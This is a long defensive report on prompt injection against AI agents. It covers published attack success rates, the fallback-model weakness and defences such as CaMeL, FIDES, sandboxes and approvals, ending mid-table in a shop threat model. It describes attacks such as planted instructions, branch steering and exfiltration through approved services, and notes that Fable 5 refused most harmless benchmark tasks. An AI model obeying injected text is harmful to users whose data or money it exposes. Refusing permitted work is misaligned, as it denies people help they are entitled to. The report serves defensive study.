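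The computer-use test of Opus 5 shows how uneven the risk can be. Gray Swan's attacker made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5% per attempt. At the average rate of 0.54%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 5%, but in the weak scenario it is about 54%. An average can therefore overstate the risk for most tasks and badly understate it for one, so an organisation needs to know which kind of task its agent does.

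Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from failures, but in that case later attempts become more likely to succeed. This affects how to read the coding figures. In Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8, the 7.03% is in a column headed "1 attempt". The July card gives the same figure but defines it as the share of all attempts that succeeded, with 200 attempts in each scenario. If the July definition is right, 7.03% is not the success rate of an attacker's first try.

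### How results vary by surface and safeguard

Anthropic reports separate results for each surface, its word for the kind of environment an agent works in. For coding and computer use, the attacks came from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. For browser use, professional testers wrote the attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. The numbers in brackets are the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

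| Surface | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

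The safeguards for coding and computer use are probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity and flag tool results that look like injected instructions. The safeguard for the browser is auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

The probes stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked against Opus 4.8 in coding, but only about 28% in computer use. The number of computer-use scenarios broken at least once rose from seven to eight with probes. Anthropic attributes the increase to one successful attempt in a scenario where none of the 200 attempts had worked without them. Because there were only 14 scenarios, a single success can change the share of scenarios broken by about seven percentage points.

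The browser figures for Opus 4.8 also depend on which safeguards were running. VentureBeat, citing the May card, reports 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The July card gives 0.08% with auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. In 1,290 attempts, 0.5% would be about six successes and 0.08% about one.

The 31.5% rate is not directly comparable with the 1.4% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension, because the earlier rate was measured with safeguards and Anthropic has since replaced the attacks. The previous attacks almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8, so the company had professional testers find new ones in more complicated web environments.

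Newer models are not always more resistant to attacks. Shade's success rate in coding without safeguards was 2.34% against Opus 4.7 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. In computer use, it rose from 0.46% to 7.14%. Anthropic acknowledged a slight regression in coding with safeguards, but argued that Opus 4.8 better balanced resisting attacks with not mistaking harmless text for them. In the browser, the attack success rate was 5.9% against Mythos Preview in May and 29.7% against the later Mythos 5 in July.

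The ranking of models also changes with the test. In July, Sonnet 5 had the highest attack success rate of the five Claude models in the Gray Swan table, at 5.9%. In the browser without safeguards, it had the lowest rate of the four models Anthropic tested, at 0.93%. Mythos 5 did much better than Sonnet 5 on the benchmark but much worse in the browser. Reasoning before acting made Opus 4.8 more resistant in coding but less resistant in the browser. Without reasoning, its rates were 17.44% in coding and 17.8% in the browser. A company choosing a model for a browser agent would learn little from a coding score.

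### Stronger attackers and fallback models

Anthropic's products have classifiers that look for requests related to hacking or biological weapons. When one of them blocks a request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, the software can have Opus 4.8 answer instead. The September card was the first to include this fallback in its injection tests.

The table shows coding results from that card, all on the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks.

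| Model, with reasoning | Requests answered by Opus 4.8, older attacker | Older attacker succeeds | Stronger attacker succeeds | Stronger attacker succeeds, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | None | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 57% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 99% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 95% | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The fallback to Opus 4.8 explains most of Fable 5.1's poor result. The older attacker never succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but it succeeded in 9.77% of those that went to Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker also never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. About 64% of its requests went to Opus 4.8, and it succeeded in nearly nine out of ten of those.

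That record is impressive, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining 2,826 were not a random sample. The removed requests may have contained the most effective attacks. The combined figure is also more relevant to customers, because the software chooses which model they get. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made the agent easier to hijack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

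Fallback did not raise the attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered (0.06%) and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself (0.07%). Handing requests to a weaker fallback model adds risk only when attacks are good enough to exploit its weakness, and this benchmark's attacks seldom work on Opus 4.8 either.

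Sonnet 5's results show most clearly what a better attacker can do, because none of its requests went to another model in the test with the older attacker. On the same scenarios, its attack success rate rose from 0.3% with the older attacker to 19.47% with the better one. The 0.3% reflected the older attacker's limits as much as the model's strength. Probes reduced Sonnet 5's rate only to 15.76%, although they cut Opus 5's from 90.93% to 18.21%.

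Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive and does not expect real attackers to do as well. The attacker had trained on the scenarios used in the test and made 200 attempts at each. A criminal usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may attract attention. But the older attacker had the same advantages when Sonnet 5's rate was 0.3%, so these advantages cannot explain the increase.

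### The claim that browser injection may be solved

The Decoder reported in July that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, in products such as Claude Cowork. For the model alone, the attack success rate was 3.7%. The article's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was based on the result with auto mode on.

The result is strong evidence of progress. The same attacks had succeeded in 81 of the scenarios against an unprotected Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had kept the scenarios out of training. A program checked whether each injection achieved its goal, so the result did not depend on a model's grading. Claude Cowork always runs with at least the probes, so the 3.7% rate does not apply to its users.

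Zero successes in 129 scenarios still leaves room for some risk. If a share q of similar scenarios were vulnerable, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 129 would be

(1 − q)¹²⁹

This falls to 5% when q is about 2.3%, so by the usual statistical standard, the test cannot rule out that one scenario in 43 is vulnerable. This limit applies only to attacks and websites like those tested.

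A larger limitation is that the testers probably did not revise the July attacks after seeing how Opus 5 and auto mode responded. According to Anthropic's September card, they developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. The July test probably used the same attacks, although VentureBeat describes the browser attacker as adapting in real time. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that revising attacks in response to a defense can make a large difference.

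A live competition comes closer to a real attack. Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty for Opus 4.8 with 12 scenarios, in which testers competed for prizes without knowing which models they were attacking. Opus 4.8 was more resistant than comparable models from other developers but less resistant than Opus 4.7. The equivalent bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation when Anthropic published the July card, so no bounty result accompanied that model's zero.

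Anthropic also argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. If each missed 5% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. But they could still miss the same attacks. In Willison's example, the request to forward sales figures could look normal to the probes, and the act of forwarding them could look normal to the classifier.

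The evidence supports the claim that Opus 5 with auto mode stopped a demanding but fixed set of browser attacks in Anthropic's own product, which is narrower than the headline claim. Researchers have continued to demonstrate injections against models with low attack success rates. In August, Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) listed one against Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode.

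### Uneven disclosure between developers

Anthropic's figures attract this much scrutiny partly because it publishes so many of them. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed by the end of May 2026:

| Developer | What it tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser, with adaptive attackers and a live bounty | Attack success rates for each surface, with and without safeguards |
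| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Connectors, which link the model to outside services, with known attacks | A robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking |
| Google (Gemini 3) | No published injection test | A statement that resistance had increased |
| Meta (safeguards for its open models) | AgentDojo, the public set of simulated tasks | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% |

These results are not directly comparable. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 0.963 means that 3.7% succeeded, the same rate as Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards. But OpenAI used attacks it already knew, tested a different surface, and did not publish results for repeated attempts. On the same reading, the fall from 0.998 to 0.963 means that successful attacks became about 18 times as common from one model to the next, which is easy to overlook when both scores are so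 close to 1.

Meta's result reflects its safeguards more than any model, and AgentDojo's standard attacks are much weaker than adaptive ones. Google's statement contains nothing a buyer can compare. The Gray Swan benchmark partly fills these gaps by testing several developers' models against the same attacks, although Anthropic publishes many of the results in its own cards.

Uneven disclosure can also penalise the more open company. In May, the 31.5% rate for Anthropic's newest model was higher than any injection rate the other three developers had published, so a buyer who looked only for the lowest number would have chosen a developer that had tested less. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a surface without a published rate as untested.

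Buyers also need to check that a published rate applies to the product they will use. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 came from Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork with all their safeguards. A company that builds its own browser agent on Anthropic's API gets the model without those safeguards, so the 31.5% rate is the closer guide until the company adds its own.

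## System designs that limit what a deceived model can do

A company that builds its own agent has to supply its own safeguards, and some attacks still succeed even in the best published results. Its engineers can therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and work out what ordinary software can still guarantee. In the worst case David C describes, a prompt injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. Software can limit the damage without recognising the attack by withholding a tool or refusing certain calls to it. Such rules are deterministic controls because they hold whatever the model outputs.

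### Three rules for combining capabilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. With all three, a stranger's text can make the system find a secret and pass it on. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. EchoLeak and the first ReLeak attack both needed the browser to request an image, so never displaying external images in the copilot would have stopped both attacks, whatever the emails contained.

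Willison prefers designs that limit what a deceived model can do to buying a filter. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security, where attackers keep looking for the other 5%.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

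- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

David C favours another rule, under which a model that processes information from someone drops to that person's privileges. The rule came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

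Suppose a company's agent handles email from suppliers, and a stranger posing as a supplier sends it an email with a hidden instruction. The table shows how each rule applies to three versions of the agent, none of which waits for human approval.

| What the agent can do with the email in its context | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up contracts and show an employee plain text | Incomplete | Allowed (A and B) | Forbidden |
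| Also change suppliers' bank details in the payment system | Incomplete | Forbidden (A, B and C) | Forbidden |
| Also send email to any address | Complete | Forbidden (A, B and C) | Forbidden |

An agent that can change bank details could redirect the next payment to the attacker. The trifecta does not cover this attack because no data has to leave the company, but the Rule of Two does because it also counts changes. The privilege-drop rule is stricter than both. An agent reading a stranger's email cannot open the company's contracts, because the stranger cannot open them. If the email came from a genuine supplier, the agent could look up whatever that supplier was entitled to see.

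None of these rules stops the agent from repeating false bank details to an employee, who may then use them. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

The privilege-drop rule also prevents a lot of ordinary work. For example, an assistant that has just read a customer's proposed meeting time could not check its owner's calendar. The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

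Meta's rule is more flexible because an agent can change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and gain access to internal systems only after software has switched off its outside communication. Meta also lets an agent restart with a fresh context. But an assistant with a memory can carry planted text into the next session, as CoSnitch showed, so a new session may still contain untrusted input.

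### How CaMeL handles an email

The three rules treat an agent as a single unit. In April 2023, Willison had proposed splitting it into two models, a design called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Its results go into named variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing their contents.

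*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without ever seeing the address.

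The researchers designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to fix this by tracking where every value came from. If a user asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting, the privileged model writes a program like this:

```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="See you at the meeting.")
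```

CaMeL then works as follows:

1. The privileged model, or planner, writes the whole program from the user's request alone, before the system opens the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it with a tag that records its source.
3. The quarantined model, or reader, extracts the address. The program can require its output to have the form of an email address, which leaves little room for further instructions. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
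4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and this address is not one, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

A hidden order in the email to forward the user's contracts has no effect, because no line of the program opens a contract. If the email gives a false address for Bob, the reader may return it, but the policy check can still stop the message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) models a similar case, in which an address taken from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label.

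The tags can also record who may read a piece of data. A company could then set a policy that a contract may be sent only to people who already have access to it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the policies are Python functions that the interpreter evaluates when the program calls a tool.

The split also has a privacy benefit. Reading is usually easier than planning, so the reader could be a model small enough to run on the user's own machine, while a cloud company supplies the planner. That company would never see the emails.

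### What CaMeL costs

The planner has to anticipate everything the task may require before it sees the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. AssetOpsBench consists of industrial maintenance tasks, and MultiAgentDojo is the researchers' own adaptation of AgentDojo's office, banking, Slack and travel tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking it.

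| Model | AssetOpsBench, without CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, with CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, without CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

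Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less performance under CaMeL's constraints. GPT-5.5's results support this, but Fable 5 lost more performance on AssetOpsBench than the much older GPT-4.1. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks. On the 45 it did not refuse, CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes it became clear that another step was needed only after a tool returned its result, and by then the program could not add one. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a different one, and the program continued without accounting for the change.

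The researchers ran CaMeL without its data policies, so these figures show only how planning in advance affects task completion. A company that added policies would probably find that CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks.

CaMeL reduces task completion much more on small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with its policies on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run locally. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and the attack success rate fell from 16.66% to 0.14% (20 of 13,935 attempts). On eight models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a program that would run, even after up to ten rounds of repairs.

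CaMeL also used 93,700 tokens per task in that study, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than simple filters too, and attributed the delay to writing programs, regenerating them after errors and making extra calls to the reader.

Xu and colleagues' comparison with other defences shows why it matters who writes the policy. Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT use software to enforce limits that the agent's own model writes. Attackers succeeded 676 times against Progent, 435 against IPIGuard and 214 against DRIFT. The software enforced the rules correctly, but some rules allowed the attack. CaMeL's designers wrote its policies, so a mistake by the planner usually led to a failed task instead of a successful attack.

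CapLite, the researchers' own design, derives its policy from the tools' descriptions. Before the model reads any outside content, it must commit to every action that changes something. Software then checks that the user's request contains every detail that determines whom or what the action affects, such as the recipient or amount. No attack succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task. But it completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, partly because its plans cannot contain loops or branches. Someone who asks it to pay "the amount on the invoice" has to confirm the amount, because the request does not state it.

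### What CaMeL does not prevent

CaMeL fixes which actions a program can take, but untrusted text can still affect what happens within the program. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the model that reads the email has to write the summary, and text in the email may cause it to leave out something important. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it cannot protect someone who pastes in a passage with a hidden instruction. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences against them, adds that the policies must be correct, and that a series of individually permitted steps may still leak data.

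Attackers can also exploit branches in a program. Suppose a plan includes a step to close a website's cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can place an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent will click it to carry out that step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The attacker supplies false information that makes the program choose a harmful action already in the plan.

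Branch steering is a serious problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 branch steering attacks. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against a version of CaMeL built for computer use, so separating the planner from the reader gave almost no protection against them.

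The researchers' own system, COBRA, limits in advance which details and destinations each branch may use. It reduced the attack success rate to zero and kept 97% of the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The same team designed the benchmark used for these tests, so the limits may be harder to write for websites and tasks outside it.

Computer use also requires more complex plans. Foerster and colleagues' programs for it averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo. Their system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop applications.

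CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent hands work to another, even if both run CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. A second agent put the summary into a request to a third, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user. The third agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

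The fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel. This stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded against CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, but reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

The interpreter itself can make mistakes. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues showed that it can leave a value marked as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition. Engineers can fix such a flaw in the tracking software, but until they do, a policy that relies on the label may allow something it should block.

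### FIDES and labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that also tracks where data came from. FIDES' planner chooses one step at a time, rather than writing a whole program at the start as CaMeL's does, so it can respond to some of what it finds.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If x and y are two documents, then for anything derived from both,

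readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Software can enforce two policies before each tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if untrusted data has not influenced it, and the second allows data to go only to people on its list of readers. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both.

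If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable outside the planner's context. The planner can then have a quarantined model summarise three emails, and can send the summary to a colleague, without the emails or the summary entering its context. If the planner opens a variable, the text enters its context, which becomes untrusted. Software then blocks consequential actions, much as under the privilege-drop rule.

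FIDES can also allow exceptions for very small amounts of information. For example, if the planner needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but one bit is too little to contain a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without these yes-or-no answers. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policies, and never against FIDES with them. The researchers had labelled a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks would come from, so FIDES might protect it less well.

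The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text lets FIDES complete more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies, except for travel tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. These models are old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes with variables.

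But some of the failures are by design. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted, and a better model would not change that. FIDES also leaves some small leaks, since an outsider who can see the order or timing of tool calls may learn something about the data.

### Six design patterns

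A company does not need a system as general as CaMeL or FIDES for every job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build an agent for a particular task. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | What it permits | What it gives up |
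|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions | The model never sees the results, so it cannot act on them |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls, then carries them out | The agent cannot add a step later, and outside text can still alter what it writes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | No free-form comparison of documents, and each can still misrepresent itself |
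| Dual LLM | A planner uses the results of a quarantined reader without seeing them | The planner cannot respond to the content, and the results may be false |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program with calls to tools and readers, as in CaMeL | The program can handle only what the planner anticipated |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's wording before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot take account of details lost along the way |

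Context minimisation is the main design pattern against direct override. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount, the software can turn the request into a database search and then delete the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

Map-reduce suits David C's recruiting system. A separate model reads each CV and returns only fixed items, such as years of experience, which ordinary software uses to rank the candidates. A candidate can still lie about their own experience, but hidden text in their CV cannot make the system reject someone else. The recruiter can no longer ask an open-ended question about all the CVs at once.

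Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for specific applications. This advice helps developers more than people who assemble their own agents, and Willison says that neither these patterns nor CaMeL helps end users. Someone who connects a ready-made assistant to their mailbox and browser cannot redesign it, so their main protection is to avoid connecting a dangerous combination of tools.

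### Sandboxes, allow-lists and credentials

Developers can also limit an agent without changing how it plans. A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections that the agent's commands can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the tools its task needs and replacing broad commands with narrower ones. For example, the Unix `find` command can also run programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a search-only tool.

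A sandbox protects only what is outside it, so the agent can still damage or leak anything inside, such as the project it is working on or a key that someone left in a settings file. The sandbox itself may also have flaws, as the third ReLeak attack showed.

A network allow-list permits connections only to approved addresses. It stops an agent from sending data straight to an attacker's server, but the agent can still leak data through an approved service, as happened with Bing and GitHub, so the list works best when it is short.

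Software can also control which addresses the agent may visit on a permitted site. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. This prevents the agent from writing a customer's passport number into a new address. OpenAI also has safeguards meant to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it fetches, but says they do not guarantee that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

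An agent's credentials determine what it can do on the services it uses. If a token expires after fifteen minutes, a thief has little time to use it. But an attacker who controls the agent can misuse the token immediately, so it also needs a narrow scope. A quick expiry would not have prevented the GitHub attack described earlier, in which one token covered both public and private projects.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. For an agent that issues refunds, ordinary software can check that each refund matches an order and cap the amount.

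These limits can also reveal an attack. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. A blocked connection from a document-summarising agent is worth investigating even though no data left the system.

### Human approval

A person can judge things that a fixed rule can't capture, such as whether a payment makes sense. Human approval is therefore the usual safeguard when an agent needs a dangerous combination of capabilities, and both CaMeL and the Rule of Two rely on it for some actions.

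Asking for approval works less well when people have to approve many actions. Suppose a coding assistant asks for permission 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The programmer will see a harmful request about once every 50 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. By then, they will have learned that "yes" is the right answer and that reading the details wastes time.

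Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading messages they find annoying. Even experienced people can make such mistakes. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

Even an attentive person can judge only what an approval request shows. A command to run a setup script may look routine if the script's contents are hidden, and a payment request may not show that the account number came from a stranger's email. Designs that track where data came from could make approvals more useful. CaMeL's interpreter records the source of an address, so the software could show the user that an outsider supplied it, or skip the approval request if the user typed it.

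Some vendors have begun to replace routine approvals with automated checks. Willison reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. Auto mode uses a classifier, which does not get tired and may well be better than a programmer who approves everything. But the classifier is another model that an attacker can try to deceive, so it cannot provide the guarantee that a fixed limit does.

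### Why coding assistants are the hardest case

The designs described so far work best when an agent has a short list of possible actions and can plan them without reading untrusted text. But a coding assistant usually needs to run arbitrary commands, because building and testing software may involve almost any program. It also usually has to read the project before it can plan.

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a failing test. A CaMeL planner would have to write its program before seeing the test, the error message or the code. It could plan to read them, but the right change depends on what they contain. Foerster and colleagues identify this as a fundamental limit of both CaMeL and FIDES. Neither works well when untrusted data, such as build notes, specifies the actions that the task requires.

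Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for a coding agent, two of which have clear drawbacks. The first requires the programmer to approve sensitive actions, such as installing a package. This is tiresome, and an attacker can bypass it by making the agent add a malicious package to the code, which the programmer then installs. The second restricts the agent to trusted code and documentation, which makes it much less useful.

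The safest design for coding agents in "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" uses a quarantined model to turn outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for instance with names limited to 30 characters. A planted instruction is unlikely to survive this conversion, but the coding agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers often need from documentation.

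In Meta's example of an internal coding agent, the agent can change production systems, so Meta filters everything it reads by author and has a person review material that the filter wrongly excludes. A large company can do this for its own code if it keeps good records of who wrote what. This is much harder for a project that depends on hundreds of outside packages and accepts bug reports from anyone.

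*Twin Agent* (2026) splits privileges between two agents to try to let them fix bugs that strangers have reported on GitHub. One agent can only propose commands, which never run. The other, the "Safe Agent", runs commands of its own, and both agents see the output. The researchers tested the design with bug reports containing instructions to write or delete files. Because the planted instructions were in the reports, the test provides little evidence of what happens when a command prints an instruction from one of the project's own files, which the Safe Agent would then see.

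For now, developers can protect the machine more reliably than the code. They can run the assistant in a disposable sandbox with no valuable keys and few network connections, so a malicious command has little to steal. But the code the assistant writes is meant to be used outside the sandbox. A poisoned rule file can make the assistant write potentially malicious code into the project, as in the AIShellJack experiments. If nobody notices this code in review, it will later run on a developer's computer or a company's servers, with whatever access is available there.

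## How to write the threat model for these tools

Code that an assistant writes in a sandbox eventually runs outside it, so even a careful design leaves some risk for the tool's owners to accept. They record that risk in the threat model, along with what limits it and how they would notice an attack.

The example here is an invented online shop that sells kitchen equipment to homes and restaurants. Its developers use a coding assistant, its office staff use a workplace copilot, and an agent answers customers' tickets and can issue refunds. All numbers about the shop are illustrative.

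Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to decide what they are protecting before they list attacks. The shop needs to protect customers' records, money, source code and the keys used to put new code on its website. It also needs to protect its staff's ability to rely on the tools' output, and Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect assets like this one because they are abstract.

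Microsoft also recommends deciding early what the system should never do. The shop might forbid AI tools from releasing code to the website and allow refunds only to the card the customer paid with. Ordinary software can enforce both rules. "Never leak customer data" is a worse rule because no program can check it until someone specifies which data may go where.

### Five assumptions to replace

If the shop already has a threat model for its website, that model probably rests on some assumptions that fail for AI tools.

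| Older assumption | Replacement |
|---|---|
| An attacker needs an account | An attacker needs only a way to put text where the tool will read it |
| Internal documents are safe input | A document is only as trustworthy as the least trusted text in it |
| A patch closes the flaw | A patch closes one route, and the model may still follow the next planted instruction |
| The same input gives the same result | The same input gives a range of results, and a rare one may be harmful |
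| The user's intent explains the tool's action | Anything in the context may explain it |

The shop's list of entry points would have included the login page, and it now also needs the ticket form, every employee's email address and the box where customers type delivery notes. The old assumption that an attacker has an account still fits extractive abuse by a curious employee, so the shop should add outsiders to its list of attackers and keep insiders on it.

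Internal documents are harder to sort. Suppose an employee pastes customers' complaints into a weekly report and saves it in a shared folder. The file server lists the report as an internal document by a trusted author, but a copilot that reads it also reads the customers' words. Måløy's self-copying Word instructions spread in much the same way, through colleagues' genuine reports.

Patches still matter, since each of Microsoft's fixes for Copilot closed a channel through which data could leave. After a patch, though, the organization should keep the threat model entry open and check for other ways data could leave the tool.

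The fourth assumption affects testing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, points out that an agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions. If a hostile ticket works one time in 50, a single test has a 98% chance of missing it. The shop would have to run the test about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing the ticket work at least once.

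One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios shows why the user's intent is a poor guide. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. At the shop, a log showing that the finance manager's account opened a contract doesn't prove she wanted it opened. If the log labels the copilot's actions separately, an investigator can at least distinguish them from hers.

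Security teams have long documented some risks that they chose to accept, so Microsoft exaggerates the difference from past practice when it writes that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. The agencies recommend handling agents within a company's existing security framework, and the shop still needs its passwords, backups and software updates.

### Mapping the shop's three tools

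Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. The shop's engineers can examine that boundary by working out who could have written each piece of text in a tool's context. For the ticket agent, the obvious danger is the ticket. The order record is also a risk, even though it looks internal, because it includes the delivery note that the customer typed at checkout.

| | Coding assistant | Workplace copilot | Ticket agent |
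|---|---|---|---|
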